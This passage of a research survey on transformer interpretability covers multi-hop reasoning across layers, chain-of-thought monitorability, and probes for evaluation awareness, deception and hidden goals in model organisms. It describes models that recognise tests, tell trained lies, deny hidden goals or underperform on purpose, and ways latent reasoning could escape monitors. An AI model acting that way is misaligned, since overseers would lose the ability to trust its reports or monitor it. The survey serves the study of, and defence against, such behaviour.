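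In a second test, Greenblatt put a table for each hop into the prompt, so Claude Opus 4.5 only had to match entries, not recall facts. When the prompt repeated the question and tables, the model answered every three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of four-hop questions. Its layers are evidently enough for at least three dependent lookups. Much of the difficulty must therefore come from recalling facts from its weights, which fits the idea that some facts are stored in layers the model has already passed by the time it needs them.

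Adding a dependent step still makes questions much harder. Gemini 3 Pro got 89% of questions right when it had to add two recalled numbers, which it can look up in parallel, but 36% when it then had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum.

Multi-step reasoning also depends on training. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which a model had to identify another person before it could give a birth year. Most models trained on general text did little better than guessing. Only transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%, and most of their advantage disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of background text. Every model did well on single-hop versions of the task.

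How a model learned the facts may also matter. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes fine-tuning models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models could not combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with one learned before fine-tuning.

### In order, or all at once?

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) gives the clearest view of the intermediate step in a commercial model. It traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The researchers could also manipulate the "Texas" step, which is stronger evidence than reading it with a lens. However, this is one example in a model whose depth is not public, so it cannot show how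 the hops would be spread across the layers of a deeper model.

The pattern is less simple for longer questions. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied Patchscopes to GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, using MQuAKE, a set of questions with two to four hops. The table shows the average layer at which an entity first became readable in correctly answered questions.

| Model | Hops | First bridge entity, at the subject | Final answer, at the last token |
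|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 2 | 4.35 | 8.38 |
| GPT-J | 3 | 3.60 | 5.05 |
| GPT-J | 4 | 5.37 | 9.47 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 4.61 | 10.11 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 4.08 | 4.64 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 5.61 | 4.24 |

On four-hop questions, Llama 3 8B's final answer became readable before even the first bridge entity, which could not happen if the model resolved the hops strictly in order. Liu, Liu and colleagues suggest that early layers recall several likely entities at once, partly from the wording of the question, and that attention in later layers selects one. For example, a question that ends by asking for a country's capital might make "London" readable almost immediately, whether or not the model has identified the country.

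The averages reverse only in that one case, although reversals on individual questions also became more common as the number of hops grew. The early answer may not matter much. When the researchers disturbed the lower layers at the last few tokens, GPT-J's probability of the right answer fell more than when they disturbed the subject. In Llama 3 8B, where the early answer appeared earliest, disturbing the last tokens had a much weaker effect than disturbing the subject, so the early answer seems to have had little influence there.

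Small models trained for the task do answer multi-hop questions one hop at a time. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained models with the smallest GPT-2 design from scratch on facts about invented people, then asked questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" After enough training, the models answered new questions with two, three or four hops almost perfectly. In the four-hop model, changing the first entity had its strongest effect in layer 1, changing the second mattered mainly in layers 2 and 3, and changing later entities mattered in higher layers.

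This took a lot of data. With 20 relations, the two-hop model learned from 20,000 questions, while three hops took 10 times as many and four hops 100 times as many. Most of this growth comes from the number of possible combinations, since 20 relations give 400 two-hop combinations but 160,000 four-hop ones. When Yao and colleagues fixed the first two relations, four hops needed no more data than two. Teaching the model shorter questions first reduced the four-hop requirement from 100 times the two-hop amount to 5 times. Ordinary web text rarely provides this kind of practice, which may be why general models don't learn long chains even when they have enough layers.

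Yao and colleagues also prove a lower bound on depth. If the attention pattern does not depend on the person in the question, then for some sets of relations a model needs at least

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

layers, where k is the number of hops, p the bits of precision, d the width and H the number of attention heads per layer. The required depth grows in proportion to the number of hops, but the bound is extremely loose. With 16-bit numbers, a width of 4,096 and 32 heads, it requires one layer for roughly every 17 million hops. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem that each hop takes up layers in practice.

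### Testing whether harder problems go deeper

If models solved problems step by step inside the stack, problems with more steps should shift work into higher layers. Csordás and colleagues summarised where the work happens with a depth score:

d = Σ l · eₗ / Σ eₗ

Here eₗ is the effect on later tokens of skipping layer l. The score rises when higher layers matter more. For example, if the effects of four layers are 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is 20/10 = 2, and if they are 1, 2, 3 and 4, it is 30/10 = 3.

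In Llama and Qwen3 models, the score did not rise with difficulty level on MATH, a set of competition problems with five levels, or with the number of hops on MQuAKE. Each level and each number of hops had 20 random examples. However, the score counts only effects on later tokens, so it would miss a final hop that a high layer performs just before the model writes the answer.

A second test, residual erasure, is used to find the layer after which the model no longer uses a token's vector. The researchers replace that vector after a chosen layer with an average vector that holds no useful information, then measure how much the predicted answer changes. If a model solves "(3 + 4) × 2 − 5 =" in order, it uses the 3 and the 4 first and the 5 last, so erasing the 5 should still change the answer at later layers, where erasing the 3 or the 4 no longer does.

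In Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, all the numbers in an arithmetic problem mattered until about the middle layer, and none mattered after that. The pattern was less clear for two-hop questions, but the second half of the layers again showed no sign of using the earlier tokens. Qwen3 models used more of their layers, but still a fixed number regardless of the step. One objection is that attention could copy a number to the last token early, where a later layer could use it. Erasing the original after that would do no damage, even if the model used that number in its last step.

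Training can change the result. When Csordás and colleagues trained 244-million-parameter models from scratch on arithmetic, later steps of a calculation did use higher layers. The effect was stronger in a looped model, and stronger still when the model was trained to predict only the answers, not the questions. Further training of Llama 3.2 3B on similar arithmetic changed little in the examples they inspected. These comparisons rest on a few problems, but they suggest that a transformer can learn to use depth this way and that general pretraining does not usually teach it to.

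Hu and colleagues compared text from HellaSwag (everyday situations), GSM8K (school maths) and AIME (contest maths). The table gives the effective depth of the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, using the cosine definition.

| Model | Layers | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 16 | 20 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 17 | 20 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 27 | 32 | 30 |
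| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 43 | 46 | 43 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that effective depth stays largely the same whatever the difficulty. In all four models, however, it rises by three to five layers from HellaSwag to GSM8K, then falls on the much harder AIME problems. Maths may use the layers somewhat differently from ordinary text, but harder maths does not move the transition higher. Under the two logit-lens definitions, effective depth changes by at most two layers, and not always upwards.

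They also tested models that DeepSeek trained to imitate the long written reasoning of R1. In 18 comparisons at 14B and 32B, these models never had a greater effective depth than their base models. At 7B, their effective depth was one layer greater by most of the logit-lens measurements. Better reasoning in these models thus seems to come from writing more, with little change in how each token uses the layers. The models learned from R1's written answers, so the result may not hold for models that learned to reason through reinforcement learning.

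### Hard tokens and hard problems

These results do not necessarily contradict Gupta and colleagues' finding that content words settle in later layers than words such as "the". A hard problem may just need a longer solution, in which most tokens are still easy.

Measurements that average depth over tokens can't detect that a longer solution has more hard tokens if the proportion of hard tokens stays the same. Suppose one in ten tokens of a written solution is hard and settles at layer 25, while the rest settle at layer 10. The average is 11.5 whether the solution has 100 tokens or 300, even though the longer one has three times as many hard tokens. This applies to MATH and GSM8K, whose solutions break a problem into written steps. Pruned models lost accuracy even on sums with a one-digit answer, so a model may also need many layers for one small step.

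This explanation does not cover MQuAKE, where the answers are short. The models may not be completing the longer chains there. Csordás and colleagues chose their questions at random, without requiring the model to answer them correctly. In Liu, Liu and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 8B failed 565 four-hop questions and answered 275 correctly while also being able to recall every fact involved. Failed questions give little evidence of how many layers a completed chain would take. Even when a model answers correctly, it could replace some of the sequential steps by recalling several candidates at once.

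A better test would compare tokens that differ only in the number of dependent steps needed to predict them, and would include only correct answers. Yao and colleagues come close to this, but they use small models and invented facts.

### What written reasoning adds

Chain of thought lets a model perform more sequential steps than its layers allow in a single pass. Once the model writes "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon", Lennon's name is part of the input, and the lowest layers can look up his wife. A 32-layer model that writes 100 tokens before its answer can pass information through more than 3,200 layer computations in sequence.

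However, text carries little information per token, at most about 17 bits for a vocabulary of 100,000, whereas a residual vector holds thousands of numbers. Csordás and colleagues point out that turning an intermediate result into a word may also remove noise from it. But models learn from their training data when to write out steps, and people rarely write down every small calculation.

The same limit helps people who monitor models for unsafe behaviour. If a plan takes more dependent steps than one pass through the layers allows, some of the reasoning has to appear in the text, where a monitor can read it. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures this limit as the length of the longest chain of simple operations, such as adding two numbers, between one readable point and the next. Operations that can run in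 parallel do not lengthen the chain, so adding 1,024 numbers in pairs takes 10 steps.

For Google's Gemma 3 models, they calculate upper bounds of 4,490 operations for the 1B model and 11,662 for the 27B model. The larger model has about 27 times as many parameters, but its bound is only 2.6 times as high. For a text of T tokens, the 27B bound is

11,322 + 20 · log₂ T

so doubling the length of the text adds just 20 operations. In a recurrent network, which carries a hidden state from token to token, the bound grows in proportion to the length of the text. A model that feeds its own vectors back in place of words could also reason for much longer without producing readable text.

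A model that can do this will not necessarily do it. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) examines CODI, a method that trains a model to reason in vectors before it answers. On two-hop tasks, the model formed the bridge state in those vectors. On longer tasks, with up to 31 hops, the vectors did not show a full chain of intermediate results.

Among open-weight models, the limit has risen slowly. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related measure with a stricter definition of what counts as readable. This measure mostly follows the number of layers and has grown little in recent years. Ordinary post-training does not change it, because it depends on the architecture and on how developers train and run the model.

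Monitors also need to know how much of its available depth a model uses. *Physics of Language Models* notes that a model that takes two hops for every written step could reason twice as deeply in a chain of thought of the same length. A monitor would then see only every second step. Two-hop accuracy without written reasoning rose from about 10% in GPT-4 to 60% in Gemini 3 Pro, so models' use of their depth may be growing faster than the depth itself. Sheffield and colleagues therefore recommend that developers report their measure alongside direct tests of how well people can monitor the written reasoning.

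## Where do safety-relevant signals sit, and do they move as models grow?

A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning can miss whatever the model computes within a single pass through its layers. Researchers therefore also use probes on one or more layers of the residual stream to check for signs of lying, harmful requests or awareness of being tested. Probes tend to work better on larger models, but the best layer to probe varies widely, and there is only weak evidence that it moves in a regular way as models grow.

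### Readable is not the same as used

A probe can read a property from a layer even if the model does not use it there. One way to test for use is a steering vector, a direction that a researcher adds to the residual stream to push the model towards some behaviour. A common recipe takes the average vector over prompts that have the target answer and subtracts the average over prompts that don't:

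d = mean(h for target prompts) − mean(h for other prompts)

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tested linear probing and steering on Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with 26 layers. A linear probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer, but steering at early layers did not change the probability of the target word.

The probe's accuracy may be less impressive than it looks. Only a small minority of prompts in the steering test had the target answer, so if the probe separated the same two groups, it could have scored at least 88% by always guessing the larger one. But a stricter test supports the probe's result. Billa trained a small neural network to decode the next word from a layer's vector, choosing from about 256,000 tokens. For sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," it was right 91% of the time at layer 5. The logit lens was never right before layer 18,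 and steering had no effect at layer 13 but a clear effect at layer 24.

Many practitioners steer at the middle layer by default, which can fail completely. Billa tried to make Gemma answer "Paris" to prompts about London. Steering at layer 22 made the model complete "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". The same method had no effect at layer 13, halfway through the network. In the 16-layer OLMo 2 1B, steering worked at layer 13 but failed at layer 8.

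Across 24 concepts in five models, the accuracy of the logit lens at its best layer predicted how well a concept could be steered, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. This makes sense because a steering vector works best where the residual stream already represents the concept in a form that the output matrix can read. But the test is narrow, because a layer could use a property in some other form. Using causal tracing, Meng and colleagues did find that vectors a third of the way up GPT-2 XL affect which fact the model recalls. No single output word stands for lying, so these results also may not carry over to the properties that matter most for safety.

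A readable signal is useful for monitoring only if it correlates with what the model does. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, gave models chains of arithmetic steps with errors in the context. Their probes detected the corrupted context almost perfectly, but the scores did not predict whether the final answer would be wrong. They had expected a signal that lasted several steps to be more informative than a brief peak, but persistence did not separate right answers from wrong ones either.

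### Evaluation awareness in eleven models

The most direct evidence on whether a safety-relevant signal moves as models grow concerns evaluation awareness, a model's internal distinction between being tested and being deployed. A model that recognises tests could behave well only during them. In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) examined 11 models from three families, all released in 2024, to find the layer where this distinction is easiest to read.

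The method comes from Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, who trained probes at all 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B. In Manek's version it works as follows:

1. Take 203 artificial pairs of prompts. In a typical pair, both prompts ask whether the model knows it is being evaluated. One ends with the letter for "yes" and the other with the letter for "no".
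2. At each layer, average the residual vectors at the answer letter over each group, subtract one average from the other and scale the result to length 1. This is the probe direction.
3. Run 400 other prompts through the model, half from tests and half from deployment. Project the vector of every token onto the probe direction and average over the prompt.
4. Compute the AUROC of these averages for each layer, and record the layer where it is highest.

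Manek also asked each model directly whether each of the 400 prompts came from a test or from deployment. The table gives the relative depth of the best layer, the AUROC at that layer and the accuracy of the model's own answers. Guessing would be 50% accurate.

| Model | Best layer (relative depth) | AUROC | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.33 | 0.71 | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.96 | 0.79 | 49% |
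| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.97 | 0.79 | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.56 | 0.69 | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.02 | 0.75 | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.03 | 0.73 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.89 | 0.76 | 77% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.98 | 0.66 | 61% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.30 | 0.59 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.38 | 0.87 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.43 | 0.69 | 52% |

In Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, the signal is clearest in late layers of small models and early layers of the largest ones. The smallest Qwen model is an exception, and in the two Llama models the signal peaks nearer the middle. The shift does not require extra layers, since the 1.5B and 7B Qwen models both have 28, yet the signal is clearest at layer 27 in the smaller one and near layer 16 in the larger.

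Manek suggests that small models may rely on local cues that become separable only after much processing, while larger models represent the context more abstractly and earlier. The result for the 14B model suggests a simpler explanation. A relative depth of 0.021 in a 48-layer model is layer 1, and Manek records each vector just before it enters the layer. At layer 1 that vector is the embedding, which depends only on the token, not on its context. If the numbering is exact, the best probe for the 14B model detected only that test prompts and deployment prompts contain different words, not anything the model had computed. In the 32B model the peak is at layer 2, after a single layer has run.

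Late layers give a clearer signal than the embeddings in the 1.5B and 3B models but not in the 14B and 32B models. This may not mean that the larger models recognise tests any earlier. Differences in wording may be readable from the embeddings of any of these models, and the later layers of the larger ones may just represent the distinction in a form that this probe reads less well.

Manek used the same 400 prompts to choose the best layer and to score it, which favours layers that did well by luck. If many layers score almost the same, a small fluctuation can move the peak from one end of the network to the other. Gemma 2 27B's best layer, out of dozens, has an AUROC of only 0.59. With 200 prompts of each kind, chance alone typically moves an AUROC by about 0.03, so this peak is weak evidence of where the signal sits. Without it, the Gemma 2 results don't suggest a shift to earlier layers.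 All the scores come from one benchmark, and no model is larger than 32B.

Memorisation is a less likely explanation. When Manek gave the models the first 60% of a benchmark question, their continuations barely resembled the original text. The models also predicted the benchmark questions less well than similar ones, the opposite of what memorisation would produce.

The last column of the table shows that a distinction can be readable in a model without the model acting on it. Llama 3.2 1B had the highest AUROC but did no better than guessing when asked, and it gave a usable answer to only 60% of the questions. Gemma 2 2B answered best, although three other models had a higher AUROC. Earlier peaks accompanied better answers in the larger Qwen models, but not in Gemma.

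Manek concludes that if the signal that gives away a test is available in the network's earliest layers, making the test harder will not hide it, so the test has to look like real use, down to its wording. This conclusion holds under either reading of the shift.

### An earlier study found smooth growth

The earlier paper *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) used the same probing method and benchmark but found a much more regular pattern. Across 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, the signal grew with model size along a power law, and the best layers were mostly in the early to middle part of the network.

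The studies disagree partly because they include different models. Chaudhary and colleagues left Qwen out of their main analysis because its results were anomalous and other researchers had found test questions in its training data. Apart from Qwen, they name only ten models, and only Gemma 3 has more than two sizes. A curve through so few sizes per family can look smooth even if the signal rises and falls within each family, as it does in Manek's Qwen results. Chaudhary and colleagues also measured how far the AUROC was from 0.5 in either direction, so a probe that consistently ranked the prompts in the wrong order would count as a strong signal.

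Some of their exceptions fit the later results. Gemma 3 27B peaked at layer 3, unlike the other models in the main analysis, and Qwen2.5-32B peaked at layer 2, the same layer Manek found. Very early peaks have appeared in large models from two companies. But Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model in either study, had no such peak, so size alone does not seem to cause them.

### Probes improve with model size

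There is much stronger evidence that safety-relevant properties become easier to read in larger models. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on 20 base models from five families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Their six datasets cover true and false statements, agreement with false claims, policy violations, harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in data that the model reads). Each dataset consists of pairs of texts that differ only in the part that decides the label. For example, "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" is true, and replacing "Army" with "Marine Corps" makes it false. This makes it harder for a probe to succeed by detecting topic or style.

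They define a probe's error as 1 − AUROC. With a million labelled examples, the error fell with model size as

E(N) = A · N^(−α)

where N is the number of parameters in billions, and A and α are fitted constants. For true and false statements in Qwen2.5, A was 0.15 and α was 0.22, so each doubling of size lowered the error by about 14%. The measured error fell from 0.18 in the 0.5B model to 0.056 in the 72B model. The same form fitted the other families, but the drop per doubling ranged from 7% in Ministral 3 to 24% in Qwen3.5.

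Larger models also need fewer labeled examples. The 0.5B model needed about 8,200 to get halfway from chance to its lowest error, and the 72B model needed about 240.

The gain does not require more layers. The 1.5B and 7B models are equally deep, but the fitted error falls from about 0.14 to 0.10 between them. Every model in the family lies within 0.012 of the fitted curve. As with steering, wider layers may hold more information in an easily readable form.

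These probes mostly classify texts that the model being probed did not write. In the dataset on agreement with false claims, for instance, the assistant's reply is fixed in advance, and the probe has to detect that the claim is false. The power law therefore describes how well a model's vectors reflect the content of a text, which is easier to establish than whether the model itself is trying to deceive.

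*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, also finds that larger models yield stronger lie detectors. It compares truthful and deceptive replies to the same questions in Llama 3 models from 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion.

Gemma 3 appeared to be an exception because the probes for its largest model looked the most fragile. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tested sizes from 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes scored an AUROC of at least 0.998 on text like their training data, but failed when the style changed. Papernotes' machine-written summary of the paper (2026) gives average scores of 0.76 for the 4B model and 0.49 for the 27B across eight styles, such as pirate talk and Shakespearean English. After training on examples in several styles, however, the probes for both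 models reached about 0.98 on new styles. The larger model did contain the signal, but the narrow training data had led the original probe to rely on something else.

The best probe layer did not move steadily in one direction as models grew. According to Papernotes, it was layer 8 of 26 in the 1B model (relative depth 0.31), 33 of 34 in the 4B (0.97), 23 of 48 in the 12B (0.48) and 27 of 62 in the 27B (0.44). These positions may mean little, because when every model's best probe is almost perfect, tiny differences between layers can determine which layer ranks first.

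### Lies that a model was trained to tell

In most deception datasets, a prompt tells the model to lie. A dangerous model might instead have learned to lie during training, with no sign of this in the prompt. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, tests detectors on both kinds of lie.

For the prompted lies, the researchers used trivia questions that each model answers correctly when asked neutrally. They paired each question with one of 64 instructions to be honest and one of 64 instructions or pressures to lie. They tested four detectors on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Two were probes on the models' internal vectors. One of these, Did-You-Lie, reads the vectors after the researchers ask the model in a follow-up whether it lied. The third detector used the probabilities of the model's yes/no answers to unrelated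 questions, and the fourth was another AI model that read the chain of thought.

All four did better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. Capability here means a score on a general index of benchmark results, which does not separate the effects of size, depth and better training.

For the trained lies, Cooney and colleagues built 13 model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a particular flaw, from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. One type treats the user as female. When asked to translate "I was very pleased" into French, it uses the feminine form, and its written reasoning mentions the user's gender. But when asked directly about the user's gender, it denies having any information about it.

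Checking the reasoning matters because a model that makes a false statement may not be lying. It may have come to believe the statement or learned the reply as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of existing model organisms and found limited evidence that these models believed the opposite of what they said. This makes earlier tests of lie detectors on such models hard to interpret, whether the detectors succeeded or failed.

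The scores below are medians of balanced accuracy, where chance is 0.5. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest statements.

| Detector | Trained lies |
|---|---|
| Earlier probe | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.65 |
| Answers to unrelated questions | 0.50 |
| AI model reading the chain of thought | 0.82 |

The medians were 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies in the original 27B models. The detector that reads the chain of thought held up best, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected models whose hidden beliefs were visible in that text.

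Part of the drop comes from the kind of lie, since the earlier probe and the unrelated questions also failed when Cooney and colleagues used a prompt to produce the same behaviour about the user's gender. The Did-You-Lie probe worked on these prompted lies and failed only on the trained ones. Better results on larger models with prompted lies therefore do not guarantee better results with trained lies. All 13 models are also about the same size, so the results cannot establish whether trained lies become easier to detect as models grow.

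### Where refusal sits

Some studies of refusal, the tendency to turn down harmful requests, have looked for the weights responsible instead of a layer where it can be detected. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026) compared two safety-trained models with versions of the same architecture that lacked this training. One pair comes from the Qwen family and has 7 billion parameters and 28 layers, and the other is based on Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. In both pairs, the MLPs accounted for more of the difference in refusals than attention did, and the most important group was layers 8 to 11, counting from zero.

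This group of layers is closer to a third of the way up the network, although Zong and colleagues call it the middle. Their main tests used sets of only about 30 harmful prompts, but the same group ranked first in all six combinations of model and test.

*C-ΔΘ* (2026) also points to the MLPs, but in different layers. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, it finds the parts most relevant to refusal in layers 1 to 6 and the last layer, with few in between. The two studies used different methods and differently trained models, so both could be right. As with factual recall, the location may depend on how researchers define it.

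Neither study shows whether the position of refusal in the network changes with model size. A 28-layer and a 32-layer model are too close in depth to tell whether refusal stays at a fixed layer number or a fixed relative depth.

### One monitoring layer or several

If a team monitors Qwen2.5-3B at layer 35 of 36, the best layer for evaluation awareness, and then switches to the 32B model, it has to choose a layer for the new probe. Keeping the same layer number would put the probe a little over halfway up the 64 layers, while keeping the same relative depth, as the rough matching of layers between models might suggest, would put it at about layer 62. In Manek's test, the best layer in the 32B model was layer 2. Training a new probe at either of the other layers would not correct the choice of layer. How much worse the probe would perform there depends on how quickly the signal fades away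 from its peak, which can't be determined from the peak's position alone.

A badly placed probe can also fail unnoticed, because it still scores every prompt, and a low score could mean either that the model is honest or that the probe is reading the wrong layer. The team could retest every layer whenever the model changes, but this requires labelled examples of the behaviour it wants to detect. Such examples are scarce for lies learned in training, and the layer that works best on prompted lies may not work best on these.

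Reading several layers at once removes the need to pick one. Wu and Wei compared a probe that reads one layer at the last token with one that reads every layer at every token. For Qwen2.5-7B, the single-layer probe has 3,584 weights and the all-layer probe has 100,352, so the all-layer probe needs more training data. On true and false statements in the 32B model, the single-layer probe was better with fewer than about 9,100 labelled examples, and the all-layer probe was better with more. With a million examples, their formula predicts an error of 0.077 for the single-layer probe and 0.065 for the all-layer probe. Some of that gain may come from reading every token rather than from reading every layer.

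*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of multi-layer probes so far. The probes read six layers, spaced evenly from 30% to 90% of a model's depth. In Kimi K3, which has 93 layers, these are roughly layers 28, 39, 50, 61, 73 and 84. The training data, FIBS, consists of about 163,000 transcripts, half of which contain a statement that contradicts something the model should know.

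In the main test, models worked as agents on a harmless task, and in some runs they also had instructions to carry out a hidden one. The best probe recognised the hidden actions with an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest AI monitor that read only the agent's actions. Every probe did much worse on the smallest model of each family than on the larger ones. Results also kept improving as the researchers added training data.

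How a probe combines layers can also affect its performance. On Kimi K3, averaging six separate linear probes gave an AUROC of 0.89, while two designs that combine information across layers and tokens reached 0.98. On the other larger models, all the designs were within 0.05 of each other. Every design read the same six layers, so this comparison does not show how much better it is to read six layers than one.

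Hollinsworth and colleagues then tested the probes on seven of the UK AI Security Institute's model organisms and one of their own. On five of the eight, the probes distinguished false denials of a hidden goal from honest ones with an AUROC above 0.90. They scored 0.81 and 0.83 on the two models with a hidden belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 on one trained to do badly at maths. The probes may not be the cause of that last score, since further tests suggested that the model did not clearly believe it had the goal when the researchers asked.

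These scores are not directly comparable with those of Cooney and colleagues, though they look much better. AUROC measures only whether lies rank above honest statements, while balanced accuracy also depends on where the threshold is set. The new probes also had far more varied training data, so reading more layers may explain little of the difference. A much simpler method did about as well. The researchers asked the model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". This comparison had a median AUROC of 0.913, and their most flexible probe had 0.908.

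A range from 30% to 90% also leaves out both ends of the network, where five of the 11 peaks that Manek found lie. Layers within the range may still carry enough of the signal, but nobody has tested these probes on evaluation awareness. Adding the outer layers would include those peaks, but the probe would be larger and might need more labels.

More layers do not make up for unsuitable training examples. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* reports that the instructions given to the model while researchers collect training data explain 70% of a deception probe's performance. When a probe trained on one kind of deception fails on another, *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* attributes the failure to differences in how the model represents the two kinds, not to a poor choice of layer.

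Sometimes there may be no signal in any layer. Hollinsworth and colleagues built a model organism that steers business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and denies doing so, but behaves normally with users on the free tier. When the prompt described a business customer, the probe flagged 94% of the false denials, with a false alarm rate of 2%. When the prompt described a free user, the probe flagged only 2% of the same denials. The researchers suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal in this role, in which case its denials are not lies and there is no lie signal to detect.

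## Can a finding from a small model be carried to a larger one?

Small models are cheaper to run and easier to take apart, so researchers often study them in the hope that their findings also hold for the large models people use. Suppose that a small model completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" by ruling out the repeated name and copying the other one. Four things about this finding might carry over to a larger model:

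- **The algorithm:** the larger model also rules out the repeated name.
- **The components:** the same kinds of attention heads do the work, in similar numbers.
- **The relative depth:** those heads sit at the same fraction of the stack.
- **A tool:** a probe or steering vector made for the small model works in the larger one.

Any of these can hold while the others fail. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, makes a similar distinction and also considers when in training a mechanism appears. He notes that a head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so "head 6 of layer 4" doesn't identify a corresponding head in another model, even one with the same design.

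### The same algorithm in different heads

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) ran the first systematic test in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many points during training on 300 billion tokens. They used four tasks simple enough for small models: choosing the right name, as above; choosing "he" or "she" for a person named earlier; completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year; and making a verb agree with its subject.

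To check a circuit, they ran the model on the normal prompt but replaced the signals outside the circuit with those from a corrupted prompt, in which Mary gives the drink. If the model still answers "Mary", the circuit can do the task by itself. They kept the smallest circuit they could find that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance.

Tigges and colleagues worked out the algorithm that Pythia-160M uses for the name task. Some heads detect that "John" has already appeared. Others pass this information to name-mover heads, which attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Another group lowers the score of the repeated name. The researchers then measured how much of each step's effect went through the expected heads. The share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. It was also high in the larger models. The models differed slightly, in that one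 type of head that detects repeated names took part in the others but not in Pythia-160M. A share of 50% also leaves room for routes that the analysis did not describe.

Individual heads were much less stable, even during the training of a single model. In Pythia-160M, a head in layer 4 started copying names after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. For most of training, the main head for continuing sequences, such as "Thursday" after "Wednesday", was in layer 5, near the middle of the network. Near the end it lost this role, and a head in layer 11, the last layer counting from zero, took on more of it.

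Circuits also tended to have more components in larger models. The correlation between model size and circuit size was 0.6 for pronouns, 0.72 for both names and verbs, and 0.9 for years. Only about half a dozen model sizes were compared, so a correlation of 0.6 could easily be chance, but all four correlations are positive. A list of components from a small model is therefore likely to be incomplete for a larger one.

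A head's position does not reliably carry over even between models that differ only in their random starting weights. Trott looked for heads that attend to the previous token in nine such versions of each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. These heads appeared at nearly the same time in all 36 models, after about 2 billion training tokens, but their positions varied much more. In the 14M model, for example, the strongest head was in layer 3 in some versions and layer 4 in others. Trott measured only where the heads attend, so some of them may play different roles in their models' predictions.

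### A circuit with no small counterpart

Because Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that small models can do, their results cannot show what happens when only the larger model has an ability. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues studied such a case in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), using the 80-layer, 70-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla. On MMLU, the 70B model chose the right letter 68% of the time, while the 7B version scored 26%, about the same as guessing. The 7B model did slightly better, at 32%, when the researchers scored the text of the answers instead of the letters. It seemed to have some of the knowledge but could not match an answer to its label.

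Size alone does not explain the gap, since later 7B models with different training handle multiple-choice questions much better. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that such questions were rare in Chinchilla's training data. Still, a search for this circuit in Chinchilla 7B would have found nothing.

The methods did carry over to Chinchilla 70B, which has 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLPs. Just 32 heads and 13 MLPs accounted for 80% of the direct effect favouring the right letter. When the researchers copied the outputs of all 45 from a question with a different right answer, they recovered almost all of the model's performance on that question. Among the 32 were "correct letter" heads, which attend to the label of the right answer and copy it.

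The researchers located the last part of the circuit despite the model's size, but explaining what these heads compute was harder. On ordinary questions, the heads seemed to use a feature meaning "the nth item in a list". When the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, this explanation covered only part of the heads' behaviour.

### Mapping one model's vectors onto another's

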